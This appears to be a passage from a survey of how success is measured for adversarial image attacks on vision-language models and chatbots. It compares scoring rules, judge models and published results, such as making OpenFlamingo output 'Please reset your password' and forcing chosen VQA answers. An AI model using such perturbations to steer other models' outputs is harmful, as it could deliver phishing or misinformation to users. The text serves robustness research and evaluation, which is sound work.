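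Rules B and C favour models whose captions contain very little information. *THRONE* (2024), a benchmark for hallucination in longer descriptions, criticises CHAIR for the same flaw. CHAIR can give good scores to short, incomplete captions because it doesn't check how much of the picture they cover. A model that always answered "a picture" would never mention a parrot, so it would look perfectly robust under rule B but score zero under rule D.

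The simplest remedy is to report correct captions, wrong captions, vague captions and refusals separately, so that readers can apply whichever scoring rule suits their purpose. The Bard study reports refusals separately but not vague captions, and its results show how much both can matter.

### The Bard study

Dong and colleagues took 100 images from a dataset made for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They perturbed the images at ε = 16/255 to move their embeddings away from those of the originals, then gave the same perturbed images to four commercial chatbots in September and October 2023. An attack counted as a success only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, so miscounted or invented details made no difference.

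This rule is closest to rule A but not identical to it. A caption could be wrong in several ways and still count as a failed attack, so the success rates are lower than the share of captions with any error. Many of the successful attacks that Dong and colleagues print are clear-cut. Bard described a stone castle as two men, GPT-4V described a group of antelopes as hands, and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, described a cup of coffee as a watch.

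The first two columns of figures below are the published rates. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that both rates are shares of all 100 images.

| Chatbot | Main object wrong | Refused | Wrong or refused | Wrong, as a share of images not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 27% | 23% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 56% | 37% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 86% | 86% |

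Bing Chat refused 30 images because it detected noise in them. If a refusal counts as a failed attack, Bing Chat looks almost as robust as Bard and much more robust than GPT-4V. But it gave a usable description less often than GPT-4V, getting the main object right for only 44 images, compared with 55. Leaving out the refused images gives an attack success rate of 37%, which puts Bing Chat between Bard and GPT-4V. The refused images may have had the most effective perturbations, however, in which case 37% underestimates how often the attack would have succeeded without refusals.

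GPT-4V never refused to describe an image. Dong and colleagues attribute the attacks' higher success rate against it to its tendency to describe attacked images vaguely where Bing Chat would refuse. They evidently counted at least some of these vague descriptions as successful attacks, but they don't say how many. If 15 of the 45 successes were vague descriptions, counting only descriptions of a definite wrong object would have put the success rate at 30%, close to Bing Chat's 26%. The large gap between the two chatbots could therefore be mostly a difference in how they respond to images they can't recognize.

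Dong and colleagues concluded that Bard was the most robust of the four and ERNIE Bot the least. Bard comes first and ERNIE Bot last by every way of counting in the table, but Bard's lead over Bing Chat in the published success rates is only four images out of 100, which could easily be chance. The ranking applies only to this one attack on the versions available at the time. Newer attacks have had higher success rates on newer commercial models, although mostly under other rules.

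The wording of the request seems to have mattered little. Images that had fooled Bard with "Describe this image" also fooled it with other requests for a description, such as one to summarise the visual content.

People who quote these results can easily leave out the refusal rates. The table comparing GPT-4V, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot on the study's own code page, *Attack Bard* (2023), gives only the success rates. Someone who reads only that table might assume from Bing Chat's 26% that it described the other 74 images correctly.

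### Complaints about noise

A reply can also mention that an image is noisy and still include an attempt to describe it, so a count of refusals may miss such replies. If the caption names the right object or a wrong one, the usual rules apply. If it names neither, the researcher has to decide how to count the remark about noise.

A caption about noise doesn't show that the model recognised the butterfly, even if one could call the attack a failure because the model detected a problem with the image and didn't describe it falsely.

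Suppose a model's captions name the main object in 30 of 100 attacked images, mention only noise in another 30, and name a wrong object in the other 40. The attack success rate is 40% if the noise captions count as failed attacks and 70% if they count as successes. Readers given only the 40% figure couldn't tell this model from one that named the main object in 60 images.

### Errors without an attack

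Models also describe clean images wrongly, and these errors can end up in the attack success rate. Suppose a model captions 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and 50 of them after an attack. There are at least three ways to report this:

- 50% of the captions are wrong under attack.
- Accuracy has fallen by 40 percentage points.
- The attack has spoiled 44% of the captions that were right before (40 of 90).

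The 50% is the simplest figure, but it includes 10 captions that were wrong even without the attack. The fall of 40 points excludes these errors, but it depends on the model's accuracy on clean images. A model that is right about only 40 clean images can't lose more than 40 points, even if the attack ruins every caption.

The 44% is usually the best figure for comparing models of different accuracy, because it covers only images that the model can normally handle. It is correct only if none of the 10 wrong captions became right. But many models choose their words partly at random, so a second caption can be right where the first was wrong. If 5 of the 10 became right, then only 45 of the 50 correct captions belong to images that the model got right before, and the attack spoiled 45 of 90, or 50%. If all 10 became right, it spoiled 50 of 90, or 56%.

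A researcher therefore can't answer the question from two accuracy figures and has to compare the captions image by image. The usual shortcut is to attack only the images that the model initially described correctly and report how many it then gets wrong. Randomness can still inflate this figure, because some of those captions would have become wrong without any attack. Running the model a second time on the clean images would give a rough count of these.

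The correction is small in some experiments. In the Bard study, the chatbots got the main object wrong in 0% to 4% of the clean images. Subtracting these clean errors lowers ERNIE Bot's 86% to 82 percentage points and leaves Bard's 22% unchanged. The correction is even smaller in CrossVLAD, because clean captions almost never meet rule C. It matters most for rule A with difficult images, where a model often leaves out or misnames the original category without any attack.

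Clean errors can also affect conclusions about what makes a model more robust. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reused the Bard study's perturbed images, along with the clean versions, to test whether longer reasoning helps OpenAI's o1 models. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning, where success meant a wrong classification, not a wrong caption. More reasoning also improved performance on the clean images, so some of the seven-point drop may come from better recognition in general rather than resistance to the perturbation. The 46% is close to GPT-4V's 45% in the Bard study, but the two rates come from different tasks, so they don't show that the models were equally robust.

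For a targeted attack, readers need the rate for rule B as well as the fall in accuracy. If a model used to write "butterfly", accuracy falls by the same amount whether it now writes "frog" or "parrot", even if the attacker chose only one of them. The rate for rule B also needs a check, because a caption may mention the target category even without a perturbation. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues therefore choose images that don't contain the target. Liu and Lao instead use a judge model that compares the replies to the clean and perturbed images and counts only target content that the clean reply lacks. This matters for their images of documents and screenshots, where a clean reply might well contain a web address or an account number.

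Untargeted and targeted success rates in the same paper may not be comparable either. For the task of locating an object in a picture, *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) follows earlier work in calculating untargeted success as the drop in the model's accuracy. It calculates targeted success as the share of cases in which the model's answer sufficiently overlaps the location the attacker chose. If a model locates the object correctly in 60% of the clean images, the untargeted rate can't exceed 60%, while the targeted rate can reach 100%. A higher targeted rate therefore wouldn't show that the targeted attack was more effective.

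## Scoring a caption by its closeness to a target text

Checking for a category works when the attacker wants the model to report one particular object, but many targeted attacks aim for more, such as a whole sentence or the full content of a target image. Researchers then score the reply by how close it is to a target text, either the attacker's sentence or a description of the target image. Some accept only a word-for-word match, while others accept any reply on the same general theme, and the success rate can differ several-fold between these two criteria.

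### Exact match

The strictest rule counts an attack as successful only if the reply contains the target text word for word. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, applied this rule to the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo. The attacker they considered publishes an altered picture so that an honest user's model repeats a harmful message, such as "Please reset your password". Their white-box attack raised the likelihood of the target sentence over 500 iterations of PGD with an adaptive step size. The table gives the success rates on COCO photographs.

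| Target sentence | ε | No examples in the prompt | Four examples, only the tested image attacked | Four examples, all images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 1/255 | 51.66% | 53.20% | 86.00% |
| "Please reset your password" | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1/255 | 4.00% | 4.3% | 23.20% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4/255 | 83.80% | 89.3% | 100% |

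The examples are captioned pictures placed before the tested image in the prompt to show the model what kind of reply to give. Adding four clean examples made almost no difference to the attack. The rate rose to 86% only when the attacker could perturb the examples as well, which meant altering five pictures instead of one.

At 1/255, with no examples, the same attack on the same model produced the shorter sentence 52% of the time and the longer one 4% of the time, so readers can learn little about a model from an exact-match rate unless they also know the target sentence. In a separate test on 100 images at 1/255, the success rate rose with the length of the search, from 0% after 10 rounds to 12% after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 rounds in their main tests to limit computation, and they expected longer searches to succeed more often.

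Exact match produces almost no false successes, since no ordinary photograph would make a model write "Please reset your password". But it misses many replies that a person would accept, such as a BLIP-2 caption describing a drawing of a sports car when the target text described a sketch of a Porsche.

Schlarmann and Hein also report BLEU-4, which captures partial matches by scoring overlap in sequences of up to four words from 0 to 100. For the vaccination sentence at 1/255 without examples, BLEU-4 was 10.04, but only 4% of the replies contained the whole sentence, so some of the other replies evidently contained parts of it. For the password sentence, BLEU-4 (51.51) and the success rate (51.66%) were nearly equal. This is weaker evidence that near misses were rare than it seems, because a four-word sentence contains only one four-word sequence.

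CIDEr would not work here because every image has the same target sentence, so CIDEr would give that sentence little weight. Schlarmann and Hein used CIDEr to measure an untargeted attack, which lowers the likelihood of a correct caption. With no examples, OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score on COCO (multiplied by 100, as is now usual) fell from 84.01 to 9.59 at 1/255 and to 1.69 at 4/255. Human captions shuffled at random among the photographs averaged 3.01. Dong and colleagues had avoided this objective because a model can switch to another correct caption, but the printed examples suggest that OpenFlamingo mostly didn't. For example, it described a herd of horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. The same kind of attack at 1/255 lowered accuracy on OK-VQA, a question-answering dataset, from 34.72% to 1.92%.

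### Keyword matching

Li and colleagues scored M-Attack with a rule that gives credit for matching part of the target's content. They labelled each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o then compared these keywords with the victim model's description of the perturbed image. They instructed it to look first for the exact word and then for anything with a similar meaning, so "chew" counts as a match for "bite".

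An attack succeeds if the share of matched keywords reaches a threshold:

matched keywords / all keywords ≥ τ, with τ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

Li and colleagues describe the three thresholds as matching at least one keyword, more than half of them, and all of them, although one match is enough at 0.25 only if the image has at most four keywords. For the image of the child with the cake, "a kid on a bicycle" passes the loosest threshold and "a kid eating noodles" passes the middle one. Only a caption with all three elements passes the strictest.

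In the main test of M-Attack on GPT-4o, with 100 images at ε = 16/255, the captions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the images, at least half the keywords for 54%, and all the keywords for 13%. If "success" means that the model describes the target scene, 13% is the closest of these figures, though it may be too low because an accurate caption can omit a detail that the annotator listed. The 82% is a fair measure of how often the caption included something from the target.

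Some keyword matches are probably coincidences. Li and colleagues also ran AttackVLM, the older method, against GPT-4o at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. It matched at least one keyword for 8% of the images at every budget. A working attack should do better with a budget four times as large, and a judge model scored only 1% or 2% of the same attacks as successful. Most likely, a source image and its randomly paired target often share something ordinary, such as a person or the colour of the sky. If so, a perturbation with no effect would also score roughly 8%.

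### CLIP text similarity

Zhao and colleagues had no keywords to match in AttackVLM, so they passed the reply and the target sentence through CLIP's text encoder and took the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This method takes little compute, needs no hand labelling, and gives some credit for paraphrases. The result is an average similarity, which doesn't show whether any single attack succeeded.

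The similarity score is hard to interpret because unrelated texts don't score 0. On clean images, the replies of BLIP, a small captioning model, had an average similarity of 0.450 to the target sentences, which could be mistaken for the result of a partly successful attack. The average rose to 0.755 after a transfer attack and to 0.846 when the attacker also used the model's replies.

The baseline score for clean images also depends on the encoder. Zhao and colleagues used five CLIP text encoders and averaged their scores. For LLaVA's replies to clean images, the individual encoders gave average scores from 0.281 to 0.437. The encoder with the lowest clean average gave 0.448 after the strongest attack, close to the 0.437 that another encoder gave for clean images. A CLIP score can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the clean score from the same encoder and victim model.

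### A judge with three grades

Even with a clean baseline, a rise in CLIP similarity doesn't show how many attacks worked. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection using the example of a score that rises from 40% to 45%. The replies may have moved towards the target, or they may only have moved away from the original description and still be far from the target.

Their solution is a judge model, for example GPT-4, which reads the clean description, the new reply and the target text. It reasons step by step and gives one of three grades:

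- 1 if the reply is similar to the target text
- 0.5 if the reply has nothing to do with the original description but isn't similar to the target either
- 0 if the attack has failed

Xie and colleagues report both CLIP scores and the judge's results, and the two don't always agree. On ViECap, a small captioning model, perturbations matched to the target sentence had a CLIP score of 77.0 and a "target" rate of 69.3%. Perturbations matched to a generated picture had a lower CLIP score, 75.4, but a higher target rate, 76.6%. The disagreement is larger in comparisons between models. An attack on UniDiffuser and another on SmallCap had almost the same CLIP score (65.6 and 65.8), but their target rates were 80.2% and 47.1%.

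The target rates need some care as well. By the formula in *Chain of Attack*, the attack success rate is the average grade, so a reply that is merely wrong adds half a success. The paper also gives a "fool" rate, which counts every reply with a grade of 1 or 0.5. If p is the share of replies with grade 1 and q the share with grade 0.5, then

target rate = p + q/2 and fool rate = p + q, so p = 2 × target rate − fool rate.

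The published rates for the paper's own attack on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 are 14.5% and 28.4%, which gives p = 0.6%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, they are 12.3% and 24.3%, which gives p = 0.3%. On this reading, nearly all of the "targeted" success on LLaVA comes from half points for wrong replies that didn't resemble the target.

The target column probably includes the half points. The paper lists five attacks on each of the two LLaVA models, and in all ten cases the target rate is just over half the fool rate, as it would be if half points counted and hardly any reply had earned a full point. Other researchers later ran Chain of Attack against LLaVA-1.5-7B with a stricter rule and a larger budget, and it reached the target for 0.1% of the images, which also suggests that full points were rare.

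The half points matter much less for the weaker victim models. Without them, the published score drops from 94.2% to 89.5% for UniDiffuser and from 98.4% to 97.3% for ViECap. Three grades are more informative than a yes or no, but only if the paper reports the share of replies that received each grade.

### Judge similarity and the cut-off

Most recent papers on transfer attacks have the judge rate similarity from 0 to 1 and count an attack as successful if the score is above a cut-off. In Li and colleagues' version, the victim model describes the target image and the perturbed image, the judge compares the two descriptions, and the cut-off is 0.3.

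With a cut-off of 0.3, M-Attack had a success rate of 95% on GPT-4o, on the same 100 images for which keyword matching gave 82%, 54% and 13%. Much of the difference comes from the judge's instructions, in which scores of 0.5 and above are only for descriptions of the same subject, and scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean "related but not highly similar". A reply that shares only a general theme with the target can therefore count as a success. If the target is a child eating cake, "a family at a restaurant table" might well pass.

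Of the 100 images, the judge counted 95 as successes, but GPT-4o found no keyword match for 18, even at the loosest threshold. The judge therefore accepted at least 13 replies with no keyword match. Some of these could be good descriptions in unexpected words, and others are probably loosely related replies that pass the cut-off.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 images and several cut-offs. The table compares M-Attack with AnyAttack, an earlier method.

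| Cut-off | M-Attack, GPT-4o | AnyAttack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Raising the similarity cut-off lowers M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 86.8% to 5.6%, with the same images and model. It also changes how the attacks compare. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate is about twice AnyAttack's at a cut-off of 0.3 and more than seven times AnyAttack's at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack is slightly ahead at 0.3 and behind at every higher cut-off. A low cut-off favours attacks that make the victim model's caption match the target only roughly, without its details.

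The table omits the rates at 0.4 and 0.6. For both attacks and both models, the rate at 0.4 is the same as at 0.5, and the rate at 0.6 is the same as at 0.7. The judge evidently used only a few values on its continuous scale, so the exact wording of the rule matters. A quarter of the GPT-4o replies scored in the range between the 0.3 and 0.4 thresholds, and if most of them scored exactly 0.3, "above 0.3" and "at least 0.3" would give success rates 25 points apart.

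A cut-off of 0.5 is easier to defend than 0.3, because it corresponds to descriptions of the same subject in the instructions, and several later papers use it. One of them, *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), introduces MPCAttack and reports 57.6% for M-Attack on GPT-4o. That is close to the 61.4% in the table and far below the 95% that readers of the M-Attack paper are most likely to remember.

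Some papers also give the average similarity, which avoids choosing a cut-off. Li, Xu and colleagues report an average of 0.48 for M-Attack on GPT-4o. An average doesn't distinguish between half the replies matching the target closely and all of them matching it loosely, so it works better as a supplement, and rates at several cut-offs are more useful. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, which presents the SAGA attack, uses a cut-off of 0.5 for its main results and adds results at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8.

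### The text on the other side of the comparison

The similarity score also depends on the source of the target text. In the M-Attack test, the victim model generates this text by describing the target image. This removes differences in style and accounts for victims that misdescribe the target image even without an attack. But each victim then has its own target text, and a victim that describes everything in general terms favors the attacker because it can give two different images the same caption, such as "people outdoors".

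The SAGA experiments use a fixed text for each target image, written by another model, Qwen3-VL-8B. All victim models therefore have the same target text, although a victim could describe the target image correctly in different words from Qwen's.

A third possibility is to use human captions. When Li, Xu and colleagues did this with Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with five captions each, the targeted success of M-Attack on GPT-4o fell from 57.6% to 9.7%. They suggest that the five captions cover more aspects of a picture than a model's single description does, so a reply rarely comes close to all of them. This is plausible for targeted attacks, but it doesn't explain why untargeted success also fell, from 91.7% to 36.6%. An untargeted attack succeeds when the reply is unlike the source image's captions, and captions that are hard to match should make that easier. The perturbations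 may have worked less well on these photographs, in which case scoring explains only part of the drop in targeted success.

The prompt given to the victim model matters for the same reason. Li, Xu and colleagues asked their commercial victim models for one sentence of no more than 20 words, which forces the model to choose a main subject. A longer description can include both the source and the target, and the judge then has to score a mixture.

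### Whether the original category is gone

A reply can be close to the target text and still describe the source image. For example, if the source image shows a butterfly and the target text is "a parrot on a branch", the reply could be "a parrot beside a butterfly". The judge in the M-Attack test had explicit instructions that extra information should not prevent a high score if it doesn't contradict the other description. Judge similarity, like rule B, therefore doesn't test whether the reply still names the original category.

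Exact match has the same gap. The caption "A herd of horses in a field. Please reset your password" still counts as a match because it contains the whole target sentence. This hardly matters if the attacker only wants to deliver the message, but it would matter in a test of whether the model can still recognize horses.

Li, Xu and colleagues handle the two questions with two separate rules, both with a cut-off of 0.5:

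- A targeted attack succeeds if the similarity between the reply to the perturbed image and the target description is above 0.5.
- An untargeted attack succeeds if the similarity between that reply and the source description is below 0.5.

The table gives both rates for GPT-4o on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 16/255.

| Attack | Close to the target | Far from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.1% | 7.4% |
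| AnyAttack | 0.8% | 13.4% |
| M-Attack | 57.6% | 91.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 63.9% | 93.0% |
| MPCAttack | 78.4% | 98.7% |

If both columns come from the same perturbed images, the table puts an upper limit on the share of replies that mix the two scenes. Only 1.3% of the replies under MPCAttack stayed close to the source, so at least 77.1% of all replies were both close to the target and far from the source. For M-Attack the minimum is 49.3%. Mixed replies therefore seem to be uncommon with strong attacks and short captions, and the targeted rate is a fair guide to the rate under the stricter rule. For weaker attacks the two rates give no useful minimum, so the replies that meet both conditions would have to be counted directly.

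M-Attack also moved at least 34.1% of the replies away from the source without bringing them close to the target. As under rule A, these could include vague replies and refusals, and some may reflect ordinary variation between two descriptions of the same picture. Chain of Attack had little effect on most of the models but still had an untargeted success rate of 36.1% on Claude 3.5. Without a run on clean images, nobody can tell how much of this the perturbation caused.

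*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines both conditions in a single definition, under which an attack succeeds if the reply describes the content of the target and not that of the source. This corresponds to rule C, extended from a category to a whole scene. If the scoring enforces both conditions, the success rate can't be higher than the rate for closeness to the target alone. A judge given only the reply and the target text can't enforce the second condition, because it has no information about what the source image shows.

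### Checking the judge

A judge model counts a share f of failed attacks as successes (its false-positive rate) and recognizes only a share s of real successes (its sensitivity). Both rates depend on how the researcher defines a real success, so the people who check the judge need a written definition before they start.

Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the keyword-matching outputs by hand. To estimate f and s from a review like this, people have to label the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researcher then counts how many failures the judge accepted and how many successes it missed. Overall agreement is much less informative, because if only 5% of attacks succeed, a judge that rejects every reply matches the human labels 95% of the time.

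Checking only the replies that the judge accepted reveals false successes but not the successes that the judge missed. Limiting the check this way is tempting because there are often few accepted replies.

Published results sometimes give a rough upper bound on f without human labels. The replies a judge accepts include both real and false successes, so if the judge is better than chance, f can't be higher than the lowest success rate measured with that judge on similar replies. In Li, Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the lowest targeted success rate on each of the eight victims was between 0.1% and 0.3%. On Flickr30K it was between 1.3% and 1.8%, probably because everyday photographs of people resemble one another more. So at a cut-off of 0.5, a judge rarely accepts an ordinary description of the source as a description of the target.

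However, this check covers only the easy cases. A weak attack leaves most replies plainly about the source image. A stronger attack that partly succeeds produces vague or mixed replies. A judge is most likely to make mistakes on these, and people may disagree about them too.

Judges are hard to compare because papers seldom change only the judge. Li, Xu and colleagues, who apparently used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, found that M-Attack succeeded on 59.9% of images against LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the SAGA experiments, which used gpt-oss-20b, an open model, the rate was 62%. Both used a cut-off of 0.5, and the agreement is encouraging because the target texts also differed. For AnyAttack on the same victim, however, the two papers report 1.2% and 7%. The gap is small in percentage points, but the second rate is nearly six times the first, and the judge, the target texts or the way each team ran the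 attack could be responsible.

A cleaner test gives the same stored replies to a second judge, or to the same judge with reworded instructions, and requires no new attacks. The researcher should compare the verdicts image by image, since two judges can each accept 12% of the replies but choose different ones. Even close agreement doesn't prove the judges right, because two language models may both wrongly accept a reply that shares a setting with the target, an error that only human labels would reveal.

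### Correcting for judge error

Once a researcher has estimates of f and s, a short calculation corrects the success rate. Let t be the true success rate. The judge accepts a share s of the real successes and a share f of the failures, so

observed rate = s · t + f · (1 − t).

Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a judge reports a success rate of 12%, with f = 5% and s = 95%. These are invented figures, but the judge would strike most people as accurate. The true rate is then

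(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.078, or about 8%.

With 1,000 images, about 78 attacks succeed, and the judge correctly labels 74 of them as successes. It also labels 5% of the 922 failures, or 46, as successes. More than a third of the 120 attacks labeled as successes are therefore failures.

The same judge would underestimate the success rate of a very strong attack. An observed rate of 90% corresponds to a true rate of about 94%, because the judge misses more successes than it accepts failures by mistake when most attempts succeed. With these values of f and s, the observed and true rates are equal at 50%. Judge error therefore makes the measured differences between strong and weak attacks, and between robust and fragile models, smaller than the true ones.

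With the coincidental keyword matches on GPT-4o, this correction can be applied roughly to real data. If f is 8% and the matching misses nothing, M-Attack's rate of matching at least one keyword falls only from 82% to 80%. At ε = 4/255, the published rate falls from 30% to 24%. AttackVLM's rate falls from 8% to zero.

When success rates are low, the correction depends heavily on the estimate of f. If people check 100 failed attacks and find that the judge accepted 5, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 2% to 11%. In the invented case, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%, even if s is known exactly. With 50 mistakes among 1,000 failed attacks, the range for the true success rate narrows to roughly 6% to 9%. A researcher who wants to show that a model resists nearly all attacks therefore needs to check many failed attacks.

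The values of f and s also have to be estimated from replies like the ones under test. A judge may handle short captions well and long ones badly, or accept more false successes when the source and target show similar scenes. Using the same values for every model could then make equally robust models appear to differ. If the formula gives a negative rate, the observed rate was below f. This may be due to chance in a small sample, or f may have been estimated from replies that were harder to judge.

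## Changing the answer to a question about the image

A caption may not mention the fact that an attacker wants to change, so researchers can ask the model about it directly. They score attacks on question answering in two ways.

Researchers can measure lost accuracy by asking a model the same questions about the clean and the perturbed images. Papers report the loss, including for defended models, in percentage points or as a share of the clean score. Researchers can also choose a question and a wrong answer in advance and count how often the model gives that answer about the perturbed images. Any other wrong answer lowers accuracy but doesn't count as a success for the attacker.

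### Forcing a chosen answer

*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an early large test of attacks that force a VQA model to give a chosen answer. It tested two models, MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, and N2NMN, which assembled a different network from small modules for each question. Models of this kind picked each answer from a fixed list of frequent answers, typically 3,000 of them, rather than writing it, so an attack succeeded if the model's top answer was identical to the target.

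The attack was white-box. For a target answer t, with c as the model's current answer, the software looked for the perturbed image that minimised

−log p(t) + λ₁ · [c ≠ t] · (log K + log p(c)) + λ₂ · max(0, d − B + m).

Here p is the probability that the model gives a particular answer for this image and question, and K is the number of answers on the list. The term in square brackets is 1 while the current answer differs from the target and 0 once they match.

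The first term falls as the target becomes more probable, and the second falls as the current answer becomes less probable. Xu and colleagues set λ₁ to 1, in which case these two terms add up to log K + log( p(c) / p(t) ). The search therefore reduces the ratio between the leading answer and the target. If the model gives "red" a probability of 60% and the target, "blue", only 2%, the ratio is 30, and "blue" can't become the answer until it is below 1. (The constant log K only keeps the second term from going negative.)

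The last term limits the perturbation, where d is the root-mean-square change in pixel levels, B is 20 and m is 2. Changes up to 18 levels therefore carry no penalty, and larger ones carry a heavy penalty. The term limits the typical change, not the largest one, so the budget isn't comparable with an ε of 20/255. The average change in the finished images was less than 10 levels.

Xu and colleagues ran this attack on four sets of cases.

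| Cases | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hand-picked images, each with a question and a plausible wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
| 6,000 question-answer pairs, each tried on the same 5 images | 94.67–95.15% | 94.25–96.15% |
| 10 question-answer pairs, each tried on 5,000 images | 9 pairs always, 1 never | 9 pairs always, 1 never |
| 100 questions with answers of the wrong type, each tried on 5 images | 7.8% | 4.6% |

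The hand-picked set is small, but it is the best evidence about robustness because both models had answered all 100 questions correctly on the clean images. In the larger sets, the questions came from the VQA dataset and mostly had nothing to do with the images, so a success there doesn't mean that the attack changed a correct answer. For example, one of the ten pairs in the third row was "Is it raining?" with the target "no", which a model would probably answer for most photographs without any attack.

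Many of the hand-picked images also worked on the model they weren't made for. Of the 100 images computed on MCB, 79 made N2NMN give the chosen answer, and 60 of those computed on N2NMN did the same to MCB. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained network from which both models took their image features.

### Answers that no attack could force

The third row of the table contains 50,000 cases per model, made by trying ten pairs of question and target answer on 5,000 images. The attack worked on every image with nine of the pairs and on none with the tenth. Because the outcome depended entirely on the pair, the 50,000 cases amount to little more than ten observations.

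The attack failed on a different pair for each model. It did not make MCB answer "playing wii" when asked why a girl was standing with an object in each hand, and it did not make N2NMN answer "japan" to "Who manufactured this plane?" Each pair worked on the other model, so neither answer was impossible to force in general.

Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to the language prior. If a model hardly ever gives a particular answer to a question, whatever the image, then changing the image won't produce that answer either. The question-answer pairs that resisted the attack tended to be rare in the training data. They also asked MCB and N2NMN "What sport is this?" about 5,000 images each. The attack could force every answer that had come up at least once, and the more common answers tended to reach higher probabilities under attack. N2NMN gave fewer different answers than MCB, so the attacker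 had fewer to choose from.

The strongest support comes from the last row of the table, for which Xu and colleagues gave 100 questions of five types, such as "What color" and "How many", target answers that belonged to another type. The attack succeeded less than 8% of the time, compared with about 95% for question-answer pairs from the dataset. The images and the method were the same, so the mismatch between question and answer is the obvious cause. The explanation is less certain for the rare but sensible pairs. Several other attack methods also failed on them, but a suitable adversarial image might still exist.

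Even when a language prior blocks the target answer, it doesn't protect the correct one. For example, one attack tried to make MCB answer "partly" to the question "What animal is next to the man?" MCB never gave that answer, but after the attack its most probable answers were "yes" (4.2%), "middle" (4.1%) and "on wall" (4.0%). The attack failed by the forced-answer rule, although the model could no longer answer the question.

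### From a fixed list to free text

Exact matching was already too strict for models that picked from a list. When the question was "Where is the boy's shadow?" and the target was "to left", both models answered "left" for all five images, and this counted as ten failures.

Near misses of this kind are much more common with current vision-language models, which can answer with a sentence or several paragraphs of reasoning. Researchers often ask the model for a single word or phrase, or give it lettered options. Otherwise, they usually need a judge model to determine whether the reply is correct.

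Even with lettered options, an evaluation has to extract the answer from the model's reply. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, told their models to write at least three sentences of reasoning and then give the answer in a set form. Their software looked for the sentence that states the answer and took only the option letter from it. One of the replies they print rules out options (C) and (D) before concluding that the answer is (A), hail, so a search for option letters in the whole reply would have found three candidates.

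Some replies contain no answer. In two of the examples that Wang and colleagues print, the model stopped before answering, and they counted the attack as successful. As with refusals in captioning, this is reasonable for measuring lost accuracy, but both would count as failed attacks under the forced-answer rule.

Wang and colleagues also ran both basic tests on the same model, MiniGPT-4, at ε = 16/255. They attacked only questions the model had answered correctly with reasoning, so its accuracy started at 100%. Their most effective attack against reasoning was designed to make the model skip the reasoning step and immediately give a wrong letter. The table shows how often this attack removed the correct answer and how often a targeted version produced a wrong option the researchers had picked at random.

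| Dataset | Correct answer lost | Chosen wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 97.1% | 62.8% |
| ScienceQA | 88.8% | 64.9% |

The forced answer is clearly harder to get, but lettered options make it easier than an open question would. With four options, a model that picked at random among the three wrong ones would give the target answer a third of the time. Reports of forced-answer rates on multiple-choice questions should therefore include that baseline.

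These rates may also be a little low. To save time, Wang and colleagues approximated the model's reply during the attack and stopped as soon as the approximate answer was wrong. They then had the model write a full reply, but did not resume the attack if its answer was correct.

When a model answers in free text, an attacker can also try to force the same response to many different questions. In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), the attacker has the model's weights and searches for a single image that produces a chosen response whatever the question. Success wouldn't mean that the model had mistaken the image for something in particular, because no single response is a sensible answer to every question.

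### Whether an image that ruins the caption also ruins the answers

The same kind of attack can affect captions and answers very differently. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) tested LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP on captioning and question answering in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*. They computed the perturbations on the vision encoder alone, by pushing each image's embedding away from a text that describes the image. For VQA-v2, this text named the main object. For ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, it was a one-sentence caption that LLaVA generated.

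The table gives LLaVA's results under PGD at two budgets. The noise is almost invisible at 8/255 and obvious at 51/255.

| Task | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions matched to the right COCO image | 36.58% | 13.1% | 3.76% |
| Naming the main object (COCO) | 87.51% | 48.25% | 22.58% |
| VQA-v2 | 78.43% | 64.38% | 51.22% |
| TextVQA (questions about text in the image) | 62.14% | 51.44% | 40.27% |
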